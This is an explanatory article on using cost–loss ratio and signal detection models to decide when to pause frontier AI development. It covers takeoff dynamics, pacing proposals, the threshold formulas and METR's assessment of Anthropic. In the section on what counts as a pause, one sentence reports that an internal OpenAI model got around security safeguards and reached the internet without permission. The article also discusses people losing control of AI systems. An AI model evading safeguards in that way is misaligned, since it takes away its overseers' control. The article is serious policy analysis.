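# Cost–loss ratio models for deciding when to pause AI development

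## Deciding whether to pause AI when the signs are unclear

A cost–loss ratio model is a rule for deciding whether to take a precaution before anyone knows if the harm will come. It originated in weather forecasting. When frost is possible, a highway department has to decide in the afternoon whether to salt the roads, but it only learns overnight whether they froze. The department can work out which nights salting is worth the money from the cost of salting, the loss an icy road would cause, and the forecast probability of frost.

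AI companies and governments face the same kind of choice. AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and this may have started an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps speeding itself up. If it has, a pause in developing frontier AI (the most capable models) might prevent an enormous loss. If it has not, a pause would delay new medicines, scientific results and revenue, and add little safety. Nobody can yet say with confidence which is true, but waiting until the answer is clear is also dangerous. A group of AI researchers and executives warned in September 2026 that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

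### How AI research could speed itself up

Self-accelerating AI progress, or takeoff, is AI progress that speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. An intelligence explosion is an extreme takeoff, in which years of progress happen in months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build an even better one.

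The version discussed in 2026 does not need such a machine at the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the September warning, describes a feedback loop. AI systems get better and faster at research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. A company can run many copies of a model at once, so Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts at this work, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Software matters most in this loop because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing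 and construction.

Several things work against rapid AI progress. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and developers can't get more of either on demand. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. A long training run can take three months or more, even if a very capable AI system planned it.

Economists use one number, r, the returns to research effort, to compare the growth of the research workforce with the rising difficulty of the problems. If AI does all of the research, progress slows over time when r is below 1, continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if r held at those levels and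 nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Those conditions are far from certain, because the data are thin, the models are simplified, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would hold back progress.

Ord adds a quantity that most of these models leave out, the generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes. The most explosive kind of growth, where the curve heads towards vertical, can happen only if the generation time keeps shrinking, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. This matters for policy because a rule can lengthen the generation time even when nobody knows the value of r.

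### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about pausing often treat the following as one claim:

- AI is speeding up AI research.
- The speed-up feeds on itself.
- The result will be catastrophic.

Each can be true while the next is false. Suppose a laboratory gives its researchers an AI model that doubles their pace, and the pace then stays there. AI is speeding up the research, but the gains don't compound. At a rival laboratory, the first model also doubles the pace, but the next two raise it to three and then four and a half times the original rate because each model does more of the work on its successor, so only the rival is in takeoff. While each laboratory has only its first model, an outsider could not tell them apart, and their own staff might not do much better.

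The best-supported claim is that AI speeds up research. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, in March 2026 AI did 1% of the research and development work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with only broad human supervision. By August the share was 26%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, as Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

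It is less clear whether the speed-up feeds on itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it has started to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Chan and colleagues, writing in the same month, judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion but were probably getting close. These views are compatible, because AI can speed up its own development for some time before an explosion, and an explosion may never happen. Ord describes three possible outcomes of self-improvement: capabilities explode, progress speeds up by some fixed multiple, or the gains fizzle out.

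Whether catastrophe would follow is a further question. Chan and colleagues give three reasons to fear it. New capabilities could develop faster than society's defences, people could lose control of systems they no longer understand, and whoever held a small lead could turn it into a decisive one. They also give reasons why it might not happen. AI could become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give people time to respond. Physical experiments and supply chains would still be slow, and safety research would speed up too. METR separated the question of catastrophic risk from that of automated research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but still found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's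 early warning threshold for automated research.

In the cost–loss model, the probability p reflects doubt about whether takeoff has begun, and the size of the loss reflects doubt about whether takeoff would end badly. Someone who expects a takeoff to turn out fine should therefore use a smaller loss but leave p unchanged, because lowering both would count the same doubt twice.

### Why an observer may not know

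Weather stations publish their readings, but the best evidence about takeoff is held by a handful of companies, which use their new systems internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues note that existing reporting laws either don't cover this internal use or don't specify what companies should report, and that voluntary disclosure is patchy.

Access to a company's internal data helps only to a limited extent. METR spent weeks examining Anthropic's, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so the public cannot check the reasoning. Publishing everything would not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to put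 it together. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Observers also disagree about what the facts mean. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some who see researchers' use of AI tools as the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others see it as closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

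### What counts as a pause

In a cost–loss model of this decision, a pause is any enforced halt or delay in improving frontier AI capabilities, from a waiting period of days to a stop of years. This definition is broader than everyday usage, and Amodei would object to it. In September he proposed "pacing", which means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He said this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also distinguishes stopping from choosing a speed, but complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve in practice.

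On November 30, Amodei (2026) got more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements, one of them a speed limit on AI that improves AI, while repeating that a full stop would be infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, in a passage that Lifland (2026) reproduced in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to draw a line somewhere between mundane uses, such as having AI write code that filters data, and a future in which AI builds its own successors with no human involvement.

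Anthropic's own version is milder. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter post *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between the 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to commercial pressure. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. The company also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

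Others want far more. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and expects many years of slowdown to be necessary. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The nominal length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays AI progress. Lifland's modelling suggests that the 60-to-90-day wait would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by about two weeks if it applied throughout takeoff. The six-week pretraining delay adds only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the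 delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at 126 days for the 60-day wait and 37 for the 14-day one. A waiting period lengthens Ord's generation time, but the feedback loop continues because researchers would keep working with the last model they had, which is only slightly worse. All of these figures come from one family of models with wide error bars, so they are more useful as a guide to scale than as forecasts.

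Even a measure that gains almost no time can put the company that adopts it at a serious disadvantage. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

People proposed pauses as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, so there was no good use for the extra time. There is a good use for it now. The signs have also changed. In November, Anthropic said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Google DeepMind attributed the leap in its latest Gemini model to self-improvement, as Constantin reported. A waiting period has now been proposed as federal law, so legislators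 may have to decide before the evidence is clear.

### Four outcomes and their expected cost

Whatever form the pause takes, there are two choices and two possible states of the world. In the table, pausing costs 2 and an unstopped takeoff costs 20. These figures are illustrative and can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

| | Takeoff has begun | Takeoff has not begun |
|---|---|---|
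| **Pause** | Justified pause: 2 | False alarm: 2 |
| **Carry on** | Missed detection: 20 | Correct restraint: 0 |

The 20 is an average, since an unstopped takeoff might end well. The table covers the simplest case as a starting point, so it also assumes that a pause costs the same in both columns and prevents the whole loss, which the estimates above already make doubtful.

A decision-maker does not know which column is true and has only a credence, the probability that a person or group gives to a claim. Forecasters can test their credences. For example, if they gave a 30% chance of ice on each of a hundred nights, the road should have frozen on about thirty of them. A credence about takeoff cannot be tested this way because no one has a record of past takeoffs, so it is a judgement on which well-informed people can reasonably differ.

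The expected cost of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose salting a road costs $2,000 and letting it freeze costs $20,000 in crashes and closures (illustrative figures again). On a night with a 5% chance of ice, leaving the road unsalted has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000, which is less than the price of the salt. At 30%, the expected cost rises to $6,000, so the road should be salted. Over a hundred nights with a 30% chance of ice, salting every time costs $200,000, while never salting costs about $600,000.

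On about seventy of those hundred nights, the roads turn out not to need salt. These are false alarms, but sending the trucks was still the right decision given what the department knew that afternoon.

Nobody will face a hundred takeoffs, so the expected cost of pausing or carrying on weights each outcome by how likely the decision-maker thinks it is. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated decisions. Suppose pausing costs 2. At a 5% credence that takeoff has begun, carrying on has an expected cost of 1, so a decision-maker can take the danger entirely seriously and still be right to carry on. At 30%, carrying on has an expected cost of 6, so on these numbers they should pause even though they think takeoff has probably not begun. Pausing has the lower expected cost above some credence between 5% and 30%.

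## The cost–loss rule and how its threshold is derived

In the running example, carrying on has the lower expected cost at a 5% credence, and pausing does at 30%. Meteorologists derived the formula for the crossover point while trying to measure the value of weather forecasts to their users.

Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham each published an early version of the rule in 1922, but using yes-or-no forecasts, according to Wilks in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*. In 1950 Jack Thompson and Irving Gringorten each derived a version that used probabilities. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Glenn Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule minimizes long-run expenses for someone who faces the same decision repeatedly. Allan Murphy developed the model from the 1960s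 onwards. His 1969 paper expressed it in terms of utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding, so the rule can also cover losses that have no market price.

Gringorten wanted forecasts to give probabilities so that the forecaster could estimate the chance of frost and the farmer, who knows what the crop is worth, could decide what to do about it. A forecaster who can only announce "frost" or "no frost" has to pick a cut-off, say 50%, which suits only farmers whose threshold is also 50%. Wilks objects that such a forecaster in effect decides for people without knowing their finances. A panel of AI experts would be in the same position if it announced only whether takeoff had begun. If it published a probability instead, people who disagree about the cost of a pause could all use it.

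### The basic rule

The simplest case keeps the assumptions of the table of four outcomes, with C for the cost of a pause, L for the loss from an unstopped takeoff and p for the credence that takeoff has begun. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, set out the derivation for someone deciding whether to cancel an outdoor event, and it carries over directly:

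1. Pausing costs C if takeoff has begun and C if it has not. Its expected cost is pC + (1 − p)C, which is just C.
2. Carrying on costs L if takeoff has begun and nothing if it has not. Its expected cost is pL.
3. Pausing is cheaper when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives **p > C/L**.

The threshold p* is therefore the cost–loss ratio, C/L. With C = 2 and L = 20, it is 10%. At that credence, pausing and carrying on both have an expected cost of 2. The expected cost of carrying on is 1.8 at 9%, slightly better than pausing, and 2.2 at 11%, slightly worse.

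Because the threshold is a ratio, the units cancel. Two people can disagree about whether a pause would cost billions or trillions of dollars and still agree on a threshold of 10%, as long as they both think an unstopped takeoff would be ten times as bad as the pause. If a pause would cost more than the loss it prevents, the threshold is above 100% and pausing is never justified under the rule.

Thresholds of around 10% or lower are common where people have calculated them, though 10% may look low for a step as drastic as a pause. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published cost–loss ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower who follows the rule will cover the crop whenever the chance of rain exceeds 3%. These examples show that a precaution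 can make sense even when the danger is improbable, but they don't show that 10% is the right threshold for AI, where C and L are far harder to estimate.

### The general rule

A pause during a real takeoff might cost more or less than a pause in response to a false alarm, and it might not prevent the whole loss. The general rule therefore uses C₁ for the cost of the pause when takeoff has begun and e for the fraction of the loss L that the pause prevents, so a loss of (1 − e)L remains.

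| | Takeoff has begun | Takeoff has not begun |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | C₁ + (1 − e)L | C |
| **Carry on** | L | 0 |

The zero is a reference point, and every other entry is measured relative to it. For example, if a pause brought some safety benefit even without a takeoff, C would be smaller.

The expected cost of pausing is now p[C₁ + (1 − e)L] + (1 − p)C, while the expected cost of carrying on is still pL. Pausing is cheaper when

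p[C₁ + (1 − e)L] + (1 − p)C < pL.

Moving the takeoff terms to the right-hand side gives

(1 − p)C < p(eL − C₁).

On the left is the cost of a false alarm, weighted by the chance that the alarm is false. On the right is what a justified pause saves after paying for itself, weighted by the chance that takeoff is real. Adding pC to both sides and then dividing gives the threshold:

**p\* = C / (C + eL − C₁)**

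Richardson derives the same result for any four costs. If the pause prevents the entire loss (e = 1) and costs the same in both cases (C₁ = C), the two cost terms in the denominator cancel and the formula reduces to C/L. The formula applies only if eL is greater than C₁. Otherwise a pause costs at least as much as it saves even when takeoff is certain, so no credence in takeoff justifies it.

Suppose that pausing costs 6 during a real takeoff and 2 in a false alarm, perhaps because pausing a real takeoff means giving up faster progress. If the pause still prevents the whole loss of 20, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 20 − 6), or 12.5%. At that credence, the expected cost of pausing is 0.125 × 6 + 0.875 × 2 = 2.5, which equals the expected cost of carrying on, 0.125 × 20.

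Tripling the cost of a justified pause raised the threshold by only two and a half percentage points. Tripling the cost of a false alarm instead, with C = 6 and C₁ back at 2, raises it much more, to 6/24, or 25%. The cost of a false alarm has more effect because a decision-maker near the threshold still thinks takeoff has probably not begun, so a pause would probably be a false alarm. Arguments about the cost of a pause therefore matter most when they concern a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

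### Probability and odds

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. They write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this version to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In the running example, H is 2, the cost of a false alarm, and B is 18, because a justified pause prevents a loss of 20 and costs 2. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 18/2), which is again 10%.

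The regret of a miss, 18 here, is the extra amount that a missed detection costs compared with a justified pause. Some writers divide the cost of a false alarm by this regret, C/(L − C), and get 2/18, or about 0.11. This is the 10% threshold expressed as odds, though it is commonly mistaken for a probability threshold of 11%. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9. Odds written as a fraction x convert to a probability of x/(1 + x). When C₁ is 6, the odds are 2/14, or 1 to 7, which gives a probability of 12.5%.

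Keith and Mason's *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts* uses the real case of a Qantas flight from Singapore to Melbourne. Airlines use the airport forecast to decide how much fuel to carry. An unnecessary warning of bad weather cost $1,390, and a missed one cost $10,535 more than a correct warning would have. The threshold probability is 0.117, which is $1,390 divided by the sum of the two amounts. Dividing $1,390 by $10,535 gives 0.132, which is the same threshold expressed as odds.

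The error is small here because both numbers are small. It becomes serious when C is a large fraction of L. If C were 10 and L were 20, the right threshold would be 50%, but C/(L − C) would be 1. Anyone who read that as a probability would think they had to be certain of a takeoff before pausing. Odds are still useful, particularly for working out how far new evidence should move a credence.

### Takeoff is not the loss

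Since doubt about whether takeoff would end badly belongs in L, the loss is the probability q that an unpaused takeoff ends in catastrophe, multiplied by the value V that a catastrophe would destroy:

L = qV

If, for illustration, q is 20% and V is 100, L is still 20. Substituting qV for L in the basic rule gives p > C/(qV), and multiplying both sides by q gives pq > C/V. Here pq is the probability that takeoff has begun and will end in catastrophe if nobody pauses. The same decision therefore has two correct thresholds, a 10% credence in takeoff and a 2% credence in a catastrophic takeoff.

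Mixing them up can reverse the decision. On these numbers, someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that takeoff has begun should pause, because 15% is above the 10% threshold for takeoff. If they first multiply by q to allow for the chance that takeoff ends well, they get 3%, which they should compare with the 2% threshold. Comparing 3% with 10% counts q twice, because L already includes it, and would wrongly lead them to carry on. The opposite mistake is to treat every takeoff as a catastrophe. Someone with a 5% credence in takeoff would then compare it with 2% and pause, when they should compare it with 10% and carry on.

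Medicine has the same problem. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. If doctors define the disease as the second clot, which is also the harm that treatment is meant to prevent, they count the clot twice when they apply the usual disease threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the underlying condition as certain and calculate a separate threshold for the clot. This threshold is never higher than the disease threshold.

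The wording of AI forecasts can cause the same problem. If a forecaster uses "intelligence explosion" only for one that escapes human control, their probability already includes some of the uncertainty that belongs in q. A reader needs to know which event a published probability refers to before comparing it with any threshold.

### A decision that may come only once

Weather forecasts can be tested against very large records. Wilks cites a study of about 12,000 American rain forecasts made over half a year in 1980. Users can check such records to decide whether to take a 30% forecast at face value or correct it because past forecasts were too high. These records did not exist in the 1960s, when official rain probabilities were new, and the meteorologist Edward Epstein was wary of the probabilities. On Wilks's reading, Epstein thought that when a forecaster gave a 50% chance of rain, the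 true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

The rule still works with an untestable credence about takeoff, though such a credence deserves at least as much suspicion. The expected cost of carrying on is proportional to p, so a decision-maker who is unsure of p can use its average. Suppose a minister trusts two advisers equally, and one puts the chance of takeoff at 5% and the other at 25%. The expected cost of carrying on is 1 if the first adviser is right and 5 if the second is. The average is 3, which is the same as for a firm credence of 15% and more than the 2 that a pause costs. The advisers' disagreement matters only if the minister could wait and learn which of them is right.

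A harder objection is that Thompson and Brier's result is about repeated decisions, but a government that pauses AI development once gets a single outcome. If the alarm was false, the government has spent 2 and may never face another decision on which to recover it. On this objection, the government has no clear reason to care about an average it will never experience.

The long-run argument does not resolve this, so the rule needs a different justification. Wilks also applies the rule to one-off decisions but doesn't defend doing so. Richardson offers a better starting point by describing the threshold as the probability at which someone is indifferent between accepting a certain cost C and risking a loss L. A person can have such a preference about a choice they will make only once. We can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome (no pause and no takeoff) and 0 to the worst (an unstopped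 takeoff). The threshold is then the largest chance of the worst outcome that the decision-maker would accept to avoid the cost of a pause. If that chance is 10%, the pause has a utility of 0.9.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a general version of this idea. Anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility, even in a gamble they take only once. The most disputed condition is independence, which requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both come with the same added chance of a third outcome. Some philosophers and economists reject this condition, and for them the case for the rule is weaker.

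They still have to choose, and the obvious alternatives to the cost–loss rule also have thresholds. One is to go with whatever is most likely, which means carrying on until takeoff is more probable than not. This 50% threshold is correct only if a false alarm is exactly as bad as the regret of a miss. Another is to avoid the worst case by pausing however small the credence is. Both rules imply a view about the relative size of C and L. The cost–loss rule makes that view explicit, so people can argue about it.

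The objection has more force when the threshold is tiny. If L were 20,000 instead of 20, the rule would favour a pause at a credence of one in ten thousand. Refusing to stop an industry over a probability that small would be reasonable, since nobody can tell one in ten thousand from one in a million. At 10% the objection is much weaker, because people routinely take precautions against one-in-ten risks they face only once, such as complications from an operation.

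### Risk aversion

So far, the decision-maker has been risk-neutral, meaning that a certain loss of 2 is as bad as a 10% chance of losing 20. When the stakes are high, most people are risk-averse and would accept a certain loss of more than 2 to avoid the gamble. Carter describes businesses with little capital that protect themselves more often than they would under the long-run rule, because a few losses in a row could ruin them. The same reasoning applies to a loss from which a society might never recover.

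Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez (2008), in *Cost-Loss Decision Models with Risk Aversion*, calculated how far this moves the threshold for a farmer protecting a harvest. In their model, each further unit of loss hurts more than the one before, at a rate set by a risk-aversion coefficient ρ. The threshold becomes

p\* = (exp(ρC) − 1) / (exp(ρL) − 1),

where exp is the exponential function. This is still a cost divided by a loss, but both now measure how bad the outcome feels to the farmer. Cerdá Tena and Quiroga Gómez proved that the threshold is always below C/L when the farmer is risk-averse, that it falls as risk aversion rises, and that it returns to C/L as risk aversion disappears.

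Their figures for a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 fit the running example. What matters is ρ multiplied by L:

| Risk aversion (ρL) | Threshold | How much worse the loss feels than the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | about 13 times |
| 1 | 6.1% | about 16 times |
| 5 | 0.4% | about 227 times |

Moderate risk aversion lowers the threshold by a few percentage points, which is probably less than the uncertainty in C and L. Extreme risk aversion lowers it almost to zero. The proof also assumes that a pause protects completely. If a pause might fail, the worst outcome is to pause and suffer the catastrophe anyway, and someone risk-averse enough would refuse to pause for fear of that.

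Too much caution can also cost money. Keith and Mason found that Melbourne's forecasters were so worried about missing bad weather that they warned of it once they thought it was about 2% likely. For the flight from Singapore, whose threshold was 11.7%, forecasting errors cost an average of $231 with the 2% cut-off, compared with $128 with the correct one. For a short flight from Sydney, the threshold was 0.8%, so the 2% cut-off was not cautious enough.

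A decision-maker should check what L measures before lowering the threshold to account for risk aversion. If the 20 is a sum of money or a physical quantity, such as lost years of economic output, the adjustment makes sense. If the 20 already measures how bad the decision-makers consider an unstopped takeoff, and the 2 measures how bad they consider a pause, then the ratio already includes their risk aversion and the threshold should stay at 10%.

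## How strong the evidence must be to cross the threshold

The 10% threshold applies to a credence, but ministers receive evidence, such as a benchmark trend or an evaluator's report. Most of this evidence could have appeared whether or not takeoff had begun. Signal detection theory is the standard way of deciding how much such evidence should count. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, starting from the problem of how a radar operator decides whether a faint blip is an aircraft or noise.

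### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the minister's advisers summarize the evidence in one reading, such as the measured speed of AI progress compared with a few years ago. The reading is noisy, so many such readings would form a bell curve, around a low average if takeoff has not begun and around a higher one if it has. A reading where these two curves overlap could easily have come from either.

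How much the two curves overlap depends on the discriminability, d′ ("d prime"), which is the distance between their averages measured in standard deviations of the noise. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical reading falls from its average. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reading carries no information. At 1 they overlap heavily, and at 3 only a little.

The advisers choose a cut-off and raise the alarm for any reading above it. The hit rate is the chance of an alarm if takeoff has begun, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of one if it has not. With a d′ of 1 and a cut-off midway between the averages, the hit rate is 69% and the false-alarm rate is 31%. Raising the cut-off by one standard deviation reduces the false-alarm rate to 7%, but the hit rate falls to 31%. Moving the cut-off makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely, so the advisers need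 a better signal to reduce both.

### Where to put the cut-off

The best cut-off depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if takeoff has begun than if it has not. By Bayes' rule, the odds on takeoff after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A pause is worth its cost when the new odds exceed the threshold expressed as odds. In the basic case, that threshold is the extra cost of a false alarm over correct restraint, C − 0, divided by the regret of a miss, L − C. If p₀ is the prior, meaning the credence before the evidence arrived, the rule is to pause when

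**likelihood ratio > [(1 − p₀) / p₀] × (C − 0) / (L − C)**

The term in square brackets is the prior odds against takeoff. In the running example, the cost term is 2/18, or 1/9.

| Prior credence in takeoff | Odds against | Likelihood ratio needed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 to 1 | 5.4 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.11 |

A ratio below 1 means that the evidence is reassuring. Someone with a 20% prior should pause unless the ratio is below 0.44. Evidence that is twice as probable without takeoff as with it has a ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 20% credence only to 11% and still justifies a pause. Someone with a 2% prior should carry on even if the evidence is twice as probable with takeoff, because that raises their credence only to about 4%. Two ministers with different priors could therefore agree on how strong the evidence in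 a report is and still make opposite decisions.

The quality of the signal matters a lot for the minister with the 2% prior. The table shows the results of using the best cut-off at each level of discriminability, with expected cost in the same units as C and L.

| d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.4% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 56% | 3.2% | 0.26 |
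| 3 | 83% | 1.9% | 0.14 |

With a d′ of 1, a minister who follows the rule perfectly will still miss about 88% of takeoffs, because such a weak signal rarely gives a reading strong enough to justify a pause when the odds against a takeoff are 49 to 1. Using the signal reduces the expected cost by only 0.01. Doubling d′ raises the hit rate from 12% to 56%. It also raises the false-alarm rate slightly, because a better signal justifies pausing more often.

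### Who benefits from a warning

Richardson, whose four-cost threshold appeared earlier, also derived a formula for what a yes-or-no warning is worth to a particular user:

**V = [min(α, s) − F(1 − s)α + Hs(1 − α) − s] / [min(α, s) − sα]**

Here α is the user's cost–loss ratio, s is the base rate (how often the harm occurs), H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. As fractions of L, min(α, s) is the expense of the better fixed policy (always or never protecting), and sα is the expense with perfect foresight. V is therefore the share of the possible saving that the warnings deliver. It is 1 for perfect warnings, 0 for warnings that save nothing, and negative if a user would do better to ignore them.

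A warning is worth the most to a user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. For that user, its relative value V is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. Without a warning, this user has no reason to prefer protecting to not protecting, so even modest information can decide the choice. Users whose ratios are far from the base rate already have a clear preference, and only a very good warning would change it.

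Takeoff has no base rate, so decision-makers have to use their own prior probability instead. At a cost–loss ratio of 10%, the warning with a 69% hit rate and a 31% false-alarm rate has a V of 0.38 for someone with a 10% prior. For someone with a 2% prior, acting on the warning would give a V of about −1, so they should ignore it. The warning can change the decision only for people whose prior is between about 5% and 20%. People with lower priors should not pause even if there is an alarm, and those with higher priors should pause even if there is none.

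### Red, amber and green lights

The economist Kaivanto applied signal detection theory to AI regulation in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). The weak form of the precautionary principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. The weak form of the innovation principle is that regulators should count what society loses when they block a new technology. Kaivanto argues that the two are compatible because each accounts for the cost of one kind of error, and a sensible regulator would count both.

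In the model, a regulator divides the expected cost of wrongly blocking an innovation by the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. If this ratio is low enough, the best decision is a red light, and if it is high enough, a green light. In between is an amber zone, where the regulator should wait and monitor. In the running example, the ratio is (1 − p₀) × 2 divided by p₀ × 18, which is also the likelihood ratio needed to pause. A 50% prior gives 0.11, which favours red, while a prior of one in a thousand gives 111, which favours green. How low or high the ratio must be to fall outside the amber zone depends on d′ and on how much surprise the regulator will tolerate.

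Kaivanto also considers what happens when the public stops trusting the science and so treats d′ as zero. The amber zone disappears, leaving a red light for ratios below 1 and a green light for ratios above 1. In the running example, the dividing line is a 10% prior, so people with priors of 9% and 11% would demand opposite policies, and no study could resolve their disagreement. If people also distrust regulators and risk professionals, each interest group falls back on its own estimate of the costs, and society polarises. This is a danger for takeoff because the public cannot inspect most of the evidence.

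Regulators can sometimes stay in the amber zone by using a sandbox, a trial that limits how long and how widely a company may test a product. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are poorly suited to general-purpose AI models. A regulator could list the harms from wrongly approving or rejecting a narrow tool, such as one that scores loan applications. But people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so nobody can credibly identify the harms from either error.

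The same objection applies to C and L, though how much it matters depends on a person's prior. Suppose the cost–loss ratio could be anywhere between 5% and 15%. Someone with a 20% prior then needs a likelihood ratio between 0.2 and 0.7 to justify pausing, so they should pause unless they receive reassuring evidence, whichever cost estimate is right. Someone with a 2% prior needs a ratio between 2.6 and 8.6. If their evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, whether they should pause depends on which cost estimate is right.

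Some versions of both principles do not weigh costs. The strictest precautionary version forbids an activity until scientists show that the harm will not occur. In signal detection terms, this treats L as infinite, which lowers the required likelihood ratio to zero, so no amount of reassuring evidence could lift the pause.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most informative public signal of takeoff so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica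 notes that the assessors did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

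The estimate is sensitive to how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the 1.4 figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

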